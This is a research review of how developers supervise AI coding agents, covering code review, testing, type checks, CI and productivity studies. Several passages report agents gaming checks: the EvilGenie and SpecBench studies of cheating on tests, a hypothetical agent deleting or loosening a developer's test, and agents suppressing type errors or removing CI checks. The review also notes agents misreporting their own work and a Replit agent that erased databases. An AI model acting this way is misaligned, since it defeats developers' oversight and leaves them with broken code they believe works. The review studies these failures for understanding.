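Huang and colleagues report that their 99 survey respondents modified agent-generated code about half the time. This is a rough estimate based on a rating scale. Respondents rated how often they felt they had to change the agent's output in their latest task, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the researchers interpreted the average of 3.0 as "half the time". The question also didn't distinguish between editing by hand and asking the agent for another version.

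Both methods appear in public pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by agents. In 28, a loop of feedback and revision was visible, and in another 28 a reviewer had added changes directly. In 288 (79%), neither was visible. But 54 of the 56 revised pull requests came from Copilot and Devin, and only one came from Codex, which accounted for 167 of the 364. One likely reason is that people using some tools finish their revisions before they open the pull request. If so, many of the 288 may have gone through several rounds of revision that left no public record.

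Agent-written code seems to need slightly more discussion in public code reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In a team, someone else is supposed to review an agent's code after the person who ran the agent has read it, but on GitHub that person is often the only reader. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, sorted agents' pull requests by who reviewed them and who added code. A single developer did both in 78.9% of 25,264 pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). The pull requests date from May to July 2025 and come from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent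 of bookmarks.

This figure doesn't show how carefully that one person read the code. It also doesn't show how many pull requests had no human reviewer, because each of Raida and Hou's five categories includes at least one. It should be compared with the rate for hand-written code, since many people also merge code they wrote by hand without a second reader.

Four other papers compare agents' pull requests with people's. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) counts pull requests with no recorded review, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines who took part in the review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) counts pull requests that the same user submitted and merged. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) distinguishes reviews by people from reviews by agents.

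| What the researchers counted | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 58.2% | 75.3% | *The Rise of AI Teammates* |
| The author was the only human reviewer | 40.1% | 21.5% | *3100 Opinions* |
| One person other than the author reviewed | 4.6% | 18.7% | *3100 Opinions* |
| Several people reviewed | 20.8% | 29.3% | *3100 Opinions* |
| Same user submitted and merged (merged pull requests only) | 77.5% | 57.6% | *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* |
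| Only agents reviewed (reviewed pull requests only) | 57.6% | 52.9% | *These Aren't the Reviews* |

Working alone is common with hand-written code too, but more so with agents. Agents' pull requests are more likely than hand-written ones to have a recorded review, but less likely to have one by a second person. Projects differ a good deal, though. In about half of the monthly project records in *3100 Opinions*, the author was never the only human reviewer of an agent's pull request.

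The records can also miss reviews, because a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment, as *These Aren't the Reviews* points out. Some comments aren't reviews in the usual sense, such as instructions to an agent, which made up about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on people's.

Author-only review of human-written code means that nobody but the person who wrote it has looked at it. With an agent, the developer is at least reading code that isn't her own, but she can't easily provide a second view of the task. If she forgot about customers with foreign phone numbers when she wrote the prompt, she may well forget them again when she reads the diff.

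People keep the final decision on merging almost everywhere. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 29,585 pull requests from five tools. For some tools, agents opened at least 96% of the pull requests but authorised fewer than 0.1% of the merges. This is good evidence about who has the authority to merge, but a person can merge a change without reading it.

### Whether agents make reviewers less careful

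In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared the behaviour of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after adoption.

But the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. The study compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. Because reviews changed similarly in both groups, Awan attributes the change to something that affected both, such as a general shift in how people work. The groups did differ in other ways. Adopters' pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer and their testing improved somewhat, while their coding effort stayed about the same.

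The result is a strong reason not to attribute every hasty review to agents, but it is weaker evidence that AI has no effect on reviewing. A developer can use an agent in her editor and submit the code under her own name, so a project with no visible agent activity may still contain agent-written code. If many comparison projects contained such code, AI could have changed reviewing in both groups, and the subtraction would hide the effect. Agents can also write descriptions and tests, so the improvements don't necessarily reflect more work by developers.

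### Reading code with an agent and with a chat assistant

An experiment can show more directly whether people read less code when they use an agent. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students over two 20-minute sessions each. In one session, the students used Copilot Chat, which answers questions and suggests changes that the user applies. In the other, they used Cursor's agent, which edits files itself. Each student worked on a project of their own in one session and an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf in the other, and the researchers randomly assigned which tool the student used for which project.

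They divided the sessions into cycles, each covering what a student checked between writing one prompt and the next.

| What students did in a cycle | With the agent | With the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, own project | 29% | 73% |
| Read code, unfamiliar project | 34% | 62% |
| Viewed the running app, both projects | 83% | 47% |

When using the agent, developers most often went straight from the prompt to the running app, without looking at the code or the agent's output. They most often read the chat assistant's output and then the code when using that tool instead.

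The difference in code reading was large and statistically significant (p = 0.006) despite the small sample, but part of it comes from how the researchers defined the activities. They counted reading a diff as reading the AI's output, not as reading code, so a student who carefully read the agent's diff but never opened the file would not be counted as reading code in that cycle. The researchers also counted moving between files as reading code, and students with the chat assistant had to open files to apply its suggestions. The percentages exclude cycles in which a student checked nothing, so they are higher than shares of all cycles would be. The result shows that students with an agent did less of their checking in the code files and more in the app, but not that they left 71% of the agent's changes unread.

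The students also weren't professionals, and the researchers had asked them to let the agent make the changes. Professionals may read more, especially if they will have to maintain the code. Most of the 13 professionals that Huang and colleagues observed did read more. Schutz and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the students completed the tasks, but with 11 participants they could easily have missed one.

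Checking the app instead of the code wasn't clearly easier, either. The researchers estimated students' mental effort using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Estimated effort was higher with the agent on both projects, and the gap was larger when students viewed the app than when they read code. But only three students provided usable EEG data for the agent on their own project, and the researchers didn't test these results statistically. In *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), by contrast, 24 developers completed a questionnaire and rated their workload 57.4% lower with Copilot's agent than with its question-and-answer mode. EEG and questionnaires measure different things, so both results could be right, but the questionnaire result is based on more people. Appelt and Glauben also saw their participants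 move from active collaboration to passive supervision.

### What developers check when they don't read everything

A developer who can't read all of the agent's code has to choose what to check. She can read only the risky files, look at how the parts connect, or try out the program. Any of these checks can miss a serious fault, as the phone-number field shows.

Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, proposing that agents approve most changes and that people approve only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. That position is still unusual. Of 44 documents on the future of pull requests in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), only one would abolish both pull requests and human review.

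The shop's developer might read every line of the database change and skip the code for the form. This makes good use of her time if she knows where the risk is, but she would miss a fault in a file that looks harmless. For example, to handle phone numbers, the agent might change a small function that removes spaces from text, without accounting for the payment page, which uses the same function.

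Two of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees checked interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect. Before submitting code, one looked through all the method signatures, the lines that give each function's name and the information it takes. If a function seemed out of place, the interviewee asked the agent whether it was needed. The other had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request, to see whether the main parts were there and correctly connected.

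Checking function signatures or a diagram of the code is a quick way to find unnecessary functions and missing connections, but it reveals little about what happens inside a function. For example, a function that saves a customer's details could have the right signature and still erase the phone number whenever the customer changes her address. Because the agent draws the diagram, the diagram could also show what the code was meant to do instead of what it does.

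Developers can try out the program without understanding its code, which is why this approach suited the three developers working outside their fields. It is also the only one of the three approaches that shows whether the feature works. The developer can enter a valid number, enter an invalid one, or leave the field empty, and see what the form does each time.

A developer who checks a form only by trying it out learns nothing about cases she doesn't try, or about effects that don't appear on the screen. The form could work perfectly while the server copies every phone number into a log that all the staff can read. The agent might also have duplicated an existing check, which would cause trouble only when someone updated one copy and forgot the other. She would be more likely to find either fault by reading the code. Automated tests can repeat her trials after every change, but they too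 cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

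## Tests, type checks and version control as guardrails

Guardrails are automatic checks that catch bad changes, or recovery mechanisms that undo them. Most long predate coding agents, and they work the same way whoever wrote the code. But when a check fails, an agent can repair the code before the developer has seen the fault or the error message.

| Guardrail | What it checks | When it usually runs | What the agent gets when it fails | What it can't catch |
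|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | What one function returns for chosen inputs | After an edit, within seconds | The expected and actual results, and the line | Inputs that nobody chose, and faults between functions |
| End-to-end test | The whole program, which a script operates as a user would | When a feature seems finished, often over several minutes | The step that failed, but often not the cause | Anything a user might do that the script doesn't |
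| Type checker | Whether each value is the kind of thing that the code using it expects | While someone edits or builds the program | The file, the line and the mismatch | A wrong value of the right kind |
| Linter | Whether the code contains patterns that break fixed rules | After an edit or before a commit | The file, the line and the rule | Whether the program does what anyone wanted |
| Continuous integration (CI) | All of the above, on a separate server | When someone opens or updates a pull request | A log, if the agent has access to it | Whatever the individual checks miss |
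| Version control | Nothing, but it keeps earlier versions | When someone makes a commit | Usually nothing, apart from conflicts between two changes | Effects outside the project's files |

For the phone-number field, a unit test might give the checking function a phone number that starts with a plus sign. An end-to-end test would open the sign-up page, fill in the form and look for the new customer in a test database. If the agent stored the phone number as a number, the type checker would report a mismatch wherever the site expects text. Text is better here because numeric values lose leading zeros. A linter might find a variable that the agent created and never used.

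### How much developers rely on tests

Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers, five of whom tested code more systematically when they used agents. One of the five had the agent generate tests for every change, to reinforce a habit of test-driven development, in which the test is written before the code. But developers still tested some things by hand. Two tried out interfaces, and one of them also tested a remote application. A third tested a database. Automating such tests takes more preparation because the script needs a browser, a spare copy of the data or a connection to another machine. Developers may not find that worthwhile for a check they expect to make once.

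Agents also write many tests in public projects. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 40 of 213 pull requests by agents (18.8%) contributed to testing, compared with 10 of 221 by people (4.5%). Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that agents' pull requests included tests more often over time. Those with tests tended to be larger and took longer to complete, but projects merged them at about the same rate as those without. Awan's comparison of developers before and after they adopted agents found somewhat better testing afterwards.

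However, only 38% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they relied on automated tests or CI to review agent-written code, while 63% compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected diffs. The figure for tests may be low partly because many respondents were freelance or independent developers, whose projects may have few tests. Others may run tests without considering them part of review. Testing was also the activity in which respondents most often gave agents high autonomy. Some may therefore let agents write tests and then place little weight on the results, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many respondents gave agents high autonomy in testing and also didn't rely on tests in review.

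Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One agreed on the test cases with the agent, had it run them, and checked the results because this was easier than reading the code. Another thought people had to take full responsibility for the tests, but that good enough tests would make reading the code unnecessary. This interviewee thought that if the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted, the agent could regenerate the whole program whenever requirements changed.

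Both recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. Asking an agent for the results also carries a simpler risk, because Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport their own work. The developer can avoid that by reading the test program's output instead of the agent's summary. Getting the tests right is harder, even for a function of a few lines.

### A split payment that is one cent short

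Suppose the shop wants to let three friends split an order of $100.00. The agent writes a function that divides the total by the number of people and rounds the result to whole cents. It then writes a test that expects each share to be $33.33, and the test passes. But three shares of $33.33 make $99.99, so the shop is a cent short.

The correct calculation works in whole cents. Dividing 10,000 cents by three gives 3,333 each with one left over, which someone has to pay. In general, everyone pays the whole-number result of the division, and if *r* cents remain, *r* people each pay one cent more.

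| Check | Agent's version: $33.33, $33.33, $33.33 | Correct version: $33.34, $33.33, $33.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker: the function returns a list of amounts | Passes | Passes |
| Agent's test: each share is $33.33 | Passes | Fails |
| Developer's test: the shares add up to $100.00 | Fails, with $99.99 | Passes |

A type checker can't catch a bill split incorrectly into shares of $33.33, because $33.33 is a valid amount of money. The agent's test can't catch the error either, because it contains the same mistake as the code. If the model splits a bill by dividing and rounding when it writes the function, it will probably do the same when it works out what the test should expect. An agent can also run its function and copy the result into the test. Such a test will detect later changes to the function but not the original error. It also hinders the repair, because it fails as soon as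 someone corrects the code.

A second agent that hasn't seen the function can't copy its results. But the request doesn't mention a leftover cent, so the second agent may well make the same assumption as the first.

The developer's test instead checks a rule that must hold for every order, that the shares add up to the total, so it doesn't depend on anyone's calculation of the shares. It still needs a suitable example, because the faulty function would pass with a total of $99.99, which divides evenly by three. The rule also isn't enough by itself, because shares of $100, $0 and $0 add up correctly too. If the developer adds a second rule, that no two shares may differ by more than a cent, the shop only has to decide who pays the extra cent.

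Writing the tests first can prevent some of this trouble. If the developer writes the sum test before the function exists, nobody can copy the expected result from faulty code. The agent also gets a clear target, and a message such as "expected 100.00, received 99.99" points fairly directly to the missing cent. One of Huang and colleagues' survey respondents found agents "highly effective at fixing a bug" when given a specific failing test. The order matters less if the agent writes both, because it can put $33.33 in the test as the expected result before it has written any code. The developer would then need to read the test, though it is usually shorter than the code.

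### How well agents' tests find faults

Agents' tests compare fairly well with people's on standard measures. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) used mutation testing, in which researchers plant small faults in a program, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and count how many the tests detect. Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65%, Codex's 55% and people's 57%. On average, the agents' tests caught about 8 percentage points more than people's, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 points. The agents also used fewer tests, between 58 and 503, compared with the 752 that people had written.

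But a mutation score measures how well tests detect changes to the existing code, which can itself be wrong. In the split payment, the test that expects $33.33 would catch a planted fault that divided by four instead of three, so it could score very well even though it passes code that loses a cent.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) examined the strength of assertions, the statements in a test that compare an actual result with an expected one. A weak assertion might check only that a function returns something, a test that many wrong answers would pass. Agents used weak assertions slightly more often than people did, in 14.63% of cases. The researchers had expected agents to do clearly worse.

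A more specific reason for caution is the use of mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of the program that are slow or awkward to use in a test, such as a payment service. In the shop's case, a test might save the phone number to a mock database that accepts anything. The test would then pass even though the real customer table has no column for phone numbers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that agents were more likely than other contributors to change tests and to add mocks to them. This doesn't show that the mocks were unnecessary, and the researchers leave their quality to later work.

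*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined how closely the mocks in agent-written tests behave like the parts they replace. Agents were good at producing tests that ran, and more time and more rounds of repair made the tests run more often, but didn't improve the mocks' behavior as much. The researchers sorted 660 failures into ten types, all of which can remain in tests that pass. An agent that keeps revising a test until the error message disappears may therefore get the test to run without making its mocks more accurate.

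A long series of test runs in an agent's trajectory is no reason for a developer to expect a good result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that agents with six different models ran the tests they had just written an average of 6.45 times for issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times for issues they solved. This is probably because hard problems lead to more attempts, not because testing does harm.

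### Agents that weaken tests or write code to fit them

Suppose the developer adds her sum test to the project and asks the agent to make all the tests pass. No version of the function can pass them all, because three shares of $33.33 never add up to $100.00. The agent should correct its own earlier test. But it could also delete the developer's test, write a special case for orders of exactly $100.00, or change her test to accept totals within a few cents. She could easily miss that last change in a diff, since programs often have good reasons to allow small rounding differences.

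Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems and deliberately made it easy to cheat, for instance by editing the test files or storing the expected answers in the program. Codex and Claude Code both sometimes cheated explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI also showed misaligned behaviour. This is good evidence that commercial agents sometimes cheat when they can, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary work, where cheating may be harder.

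Code can also pass its tests without fully working, even when the agent uses no obvious trick. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from small data parsers to operating system kernels. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined several features in realistic ways. They passed the visible tests fairly uniformly but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. The paper defines this gap as reward hacking. Some of it could instead come from incomplete work, since code can handle two features separately and still fail when a user needs both. In either case, a developer who relies on passing tests could miss the failure.

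She could keep some tests out of the agent's reach, as the researchers did, but then the agent couldn't use them to find and fix its mistakes. Hidden tests may not expose every kind of cheating. In *EvilGenie* they improved detection only slightly, while a language model that judged the solutions was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating. A simpler precaution is to review changes to existing tests before reading the code. Permission settings that stop the agent from editing the most important test files would make this check unnecessary for those tests, but the agent would then have to ask whenever one was out of date.

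### What type checkers and linters find in agents' code

The interview and observation studies contain very little about type checking. Huang and colleagues list how each observed developer verified the agent's work, and the list includes only interfaces, diffs, debugging tools and the command line. Developers may have used type checkers without thinking to mention them, since some may have run one from the command line and many editors underline type errors automatically. The best evidence on type checking comes from experiments and project records.

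The most widely quoted figure is that 94% of compilation errors in model-written code are type errors. A compilation error stops a program from being built. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure for short programs that models wrote in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In one example, a model passed a number to a function that turns text into a number. The punctuation was correct, but the function needed text.

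GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) uses this figure to argue for typed languages, and invites readers to imagine 94% of their projects' failures disappearing. But the 94% is a share of compilation errors, not of all failures, and a program can compile and still be wrong. Mündler and colleagues tested a method that prevents a model from writing code that breaks type rules. It cut compilation errors by more than half, but raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5% to 5.5% when models wrote new code or translated it. A model that had solved 60 of 100 problems would solve about 62 or 63.

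The models in that experiment were also fairly small, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, and they weren't agents. An agent can run the type checker, read the message and correct the code, so a type error may add only one more step. This makes type errors less serious for agents, but it also makes the checker more useful to them, since it finds mistakes without anyone having to write a test.

One company's records fit this account. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared two periods of work on a project in TypeScript and Python, which doesn't enforce types before a program runs. In the second period, when the company used a model it ran locally, a larger share of commits were fixes.

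| Share of commits that were fixes | First period | Second period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 48.4% | 86.8% | 38.4 points |
| TypeScript | 41.7% | 63.3% | 21.6 points |

The researchers think the TypeScript checker caught some of the local model's errors during the run, before anyone needed a separate commit to fix them. That is plausible, but the difference between the languages wasn't statistically significant in either period, and the TypeScript figure for the second period is based on only 79 commits. The code in the two languages probably also did different jobs, some of which need more fixes than others.

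Type checks also miss many bugs. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), which isn't about agents, found that bugs in TypeScript projects mostly involved configuration, API misuse, and errors in asynchronous code. A type checker would do little to prevent most of these.

An agent can also silence a type checker. In TypeScript, the type "any" switches off checking for a value, and a special comment suppresses an error on the next line. Both have legitimate uses. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add types to old JavaScript projects that may have no tests. If an agent can't clear an error without changing how the program behaves, it adds a suppression comment, and it marks real bugs for human review. After every edit, a hook converts the new code back to plain JavaScript and alerts the agent if the result differs from the original. Without such safeguards, the type checker may report no errors only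 because the agent has hidden them.

Linters have received less attention, but a related experiment suggests that their exact messages help agents. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three models repaired code that broke a project's architecture rules, such as which parts of a program may use which others. When an external checker gave them the location of each problem, the repair rate rose by 43 to 48 percentage points, counting only repairs that left code that compiled. The rise was 47 to 58 points when all repairs were counted, so some must have removed the violation but stopped the code from compiling. The study used one commercial checker, and free linters may help less.

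### Continuous integration

An agent may not run the tests, or may run only those likely to pass. Continuous integration (CI) runs the same checks on every pull request, regardless of what the agent ran. It also starts from a fresh copy of the project, so tests that pass on the developer's computer can fail in CI if the agent's new code depends on a file that exists only on that computer.

*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) examined 61,837 automated workflow runs triggered by agents' pull requests in 2,355 projects. In projects where agents contributed more often, a smaller share of the runs succeeded. The researchers suggest that frequent contributions by agents may make these workflows less reliable. But a failed run can also mean that CI has caught a mistake in time, especially if developers let agents open unfinished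 pull requests and use CI to find the errors. Projects that use agents heavily may also have stricter or more complicated checks, and the correlation alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

CI reruns whatever tests the project has, including the agent's test that expects $33.33. CI settings are usually files in the project too, so an agent with permission to edit them could remove a check that keeps failing. In Huang and colleagues' survey, eight respondents described CI and deployment work as unsuitable for agents, and three described it as suitable.

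### Undoing and isolating an agent's work

Version control makes a bad change easy to undo, though it doesn't show whether a change is correct. If a developer commits her own work before starting the agent, she can discard everything the agent did and keep what she had. Otherwise, the agent's edits get mixed up with her unfinished ones, and discarding the agent's edits may also discard hers.

Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed and two of their survey respondents described using version control to go back to an earlier state. Two observed developers and four respondents used it to merge the work of several agents. These numbers are surprisingly low, given that most professionals use version control every day. Developers probably take it for granted, and the survey didn't ask about it directly.

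For work that may not succeed, a developer can create a branch, a separate line of commits that doesn't change the main version until she merges it. A branch isn't enough if two agents work at once, because both would still be editing the same files on her computer. She can instead give each agent its own folder with its own branch, which Git, the most common version control system, calls a worktree. The developer whose agent changed a file he was editing could have prevented the clash this way.

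Separate copies postpone conflicts until the merge. If both agents have changed the same line, Git marks the conflict and someone has to choose what to keep. If they have changed different lines, Git normally combines them without a warning, even when the result doesn't work. For example, one agent might rename the function that removes spaces from text while the other adds a call to it under its old name. Each version works by itself, but the merged code calls a function name that no longer exists. A type checker would find this mistake immediately, which is a good reason to run the checks again after merging.

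When Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would make them give agents more autonomy, 34 of the 175 whose answers were coded (19%) mentioned ways of limiting or undoing damage, such as rollback, checkpoints and sandboxes. One wanted to be sure that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". Most of them presumably had version control already, so they may have been thinking partly of effects it doesn't cover.

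Git restores only the files that someone has committed. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from Replit, an online programming service, that erased databases, which only a backup of the data would restore. If the shop's developer reverts the commit that introduced the phone-number field, the form goes back to its old state, but the new column stays in the live database until someone removes it. Two agents with separate working copies may also still use the same test database. One agent's test can then delete records that the other's test needs, and the second agent may start to "fix" code that was correct.

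## What supervision costs and whether it improves results

Planning, approving, watching, reading and testing all take effort, which developers have to weigh against the effort that agents save them. Of the 203 respondents Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five activities this demanding.

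### How a lighter workload can go with demanding supervision

The ratings describe how hard each activity is while someone is doing it, not the total workload. Suppose the phone-number field would take the shop's developer three hours by hand, much of it routine typing. With an agent it takes her 50 minutes, and she spends 40 of those reading the diff and trying out the form. She has less work, but nearly all of it needs concentration. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job. One of their respondents said that moving from writing code to reviewing it changes "how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

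Most respondents found three activities very or extremely demanding: understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

People who found supervision demanding were only slightly less likely to report a lighter workload. Of the 128 respondents who found at least half the activities demanding, 101 (79%) said agents had reduced their workload, compared with almost 90% of the others. But these are respondents' impressions, and savings on each task can disappear if people take on more tasks. Scientific American describes research at one US technology company where employees took on more tasks and also worked faster.

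Respondents who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a correlation of 0.34) and that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working (0.37). Enjoyment seems to be distinct from satisfaction, because about a quarter of respondents enjoyed coding more with agents even though they found the work less satisfying.

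Respondents' views on whether agents were worth the money depended more on faulty output than on the effort of supervision. Those who often met a given problem, such as plausible but incorrect output, were less likely to think agents were worth their cost for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey. Doing a supervision activity often was linked to the same view for only one of the ten activities. Developers may see checking as part of their job and bad output as a defect in something they pay for, though the survey didn't cover this.

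Only two of the ten activities were linked to approving code that the developer didn't fully understand: monitoring agents while doing other work, and handling approval requests and other interruptions (the latter with a correlation of 0.22). Wu and colleagues found no significant link with difficulty in understanding unfamiliar code, which would seem a more obvious cause. Divided attention may therefore matter more than difficult code, although the two correlations are weak.

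### METR's trial and its follow-up

Developers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that showed this, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which each developer could use AI, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet for those tasks.

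Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

*Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (2025) reports that the developers spent less time coding, debugging and looking things up when they used AI. They lost more time than they saved to prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and periods with no activity on the screen. They accepted less than 44% of the generated code without changes, and reviewing and correcting it took 9% of their time on the tasks with AI.

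Checking the code therefore can't explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it takes 119 with it, and checking takes 9% of that, or about 11 minutes. Without the checking, the task would still take 108 minutes. Prompting and waiting also take time, but a developer who never read the output would still have to do both.

The result provides little evidence about today's agents, and the participants knew their projects so well that they may have had unusually little to gain. METR's February 2026 follow-up included some of the original developers and some new ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that METR called its findings for the new recruits "very weak evidence" and warned of selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a trial differ from those left out. For instance, if developers who rely on agents refuse to work without them,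 a trial will leave out the people who might benefit most. The follow-up doesn't settle whether newer tools have reversed the slowdown.

Neither experiment was designed to test supervision, because METR varied whether developers could use AI, not how closely they checked it.

### More pull requests and less human review at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer about doubled, but reviewing also changed.

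| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The researchers credit AI with only part of the increase. They compared developers' output with their own before they adopted AI tools and with that of colleagues in the same months. They estimate that AI use raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and the gain grew over months of use. The estimated gain was 44% in newer projects and 12% in those begun before 2022, where it wasn't statistically significant. That fits METR's result for mature projects.

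The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Combining the shares in the table with the volume of pull requests shows that the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although more faults should have got through if human review had been catching many serious ones. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature.

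These measures are crude, as the researchers say, and they miss production incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents said they had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. *Vibe Coding* also cites automatically collected usage records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. Bugs per developer could rise because each developer produces more code, but the rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain that way, unless pull requests have also become bigger.

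The one company is also an unusually favourable case because it sets no limits on spending for AI tools. Its records show who reviewed a pull request, but not how carefully the author checked the agent's work before opening it.

### More code without more finished features

A larger study suggests that much of the extra code doesn't result in more finished software. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University compared more than 700 software companies before and after they adopted agents, using records from between 2021 and March 2026. Lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the rate at which companies completed the tasks and features in their planning software didn't change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks.

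TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, an increase of 49%, although one summary in the article applies that figure to reviewers' comments. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes almost doubled, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%.

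Reviewers wrote roughly two-thirds more comments in total, as there were 23% more pull requests and 35% more comments on each. Some of these reviewers were AI tools, which by March 2026 left 23% of all comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). The longer delay is a poorer measure of effort, because a pull request can wait ten days for a 20-minute review.

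Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. That is the most natural reading of the figures, but finished features also depend on people deciding what to build, designing it and releasing it. Completed work could also have increased modestly, by too little for the study to distinguish from chance.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern with different measures. MIT Sloan reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. At 0.25, a large increase in AI output adds fairly little unless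 people also do more.

### Three claims about supervision

It is easy to treat evidence for one claim about supervision as evidence for another.

1. *Supervision takes time.* This has good support. METR recorded the time developers spent on reviewing and correcting AI code, and reviewers had more to do both at He and colleagues' company and in Chen and Stratton's larger sample. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which programmers using an earlier version of Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

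2. *Supervision catches faults.* This is also well supported, at least for some faults. Tang and colleagues' logs contain thousands of cases in which developers objected to an agent's work. Reviewers in Chen and Stratton's companies sent back more pull requests, although some of those requests may have been about style. Neither result shows how many faults people missed, or how many a test or an AI reviewer would have found anyway.

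3. *Developers who supervise closely do better than those who don't.* The evidence for this is thin. In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants who worked in steps resolved more issues, but they chose that approach themselves. He and colleagues found the largest gains among the heaviest users of AI, but heavy use isn't close supervision. Wu and colleagues measured habits and attitudes, not results.

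The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, because a check can catch real faults and still take more time than it saves. Suppose the shop's developer takes 20 minutes to read a diff, one change in ten contains a fault that the tests miss, and she spots half of those faults. She then finds one fault in every 20 diffs, after 400 minutes of reading. Reading only to find faults therefore saves her time only if a missed fault would take up more than 400 minutes of her time. A fault in the payment code could easily take that long to deal with, but one in a demo probably wouldn't. Reading may also help her understand the program, which this calculation leaves out.

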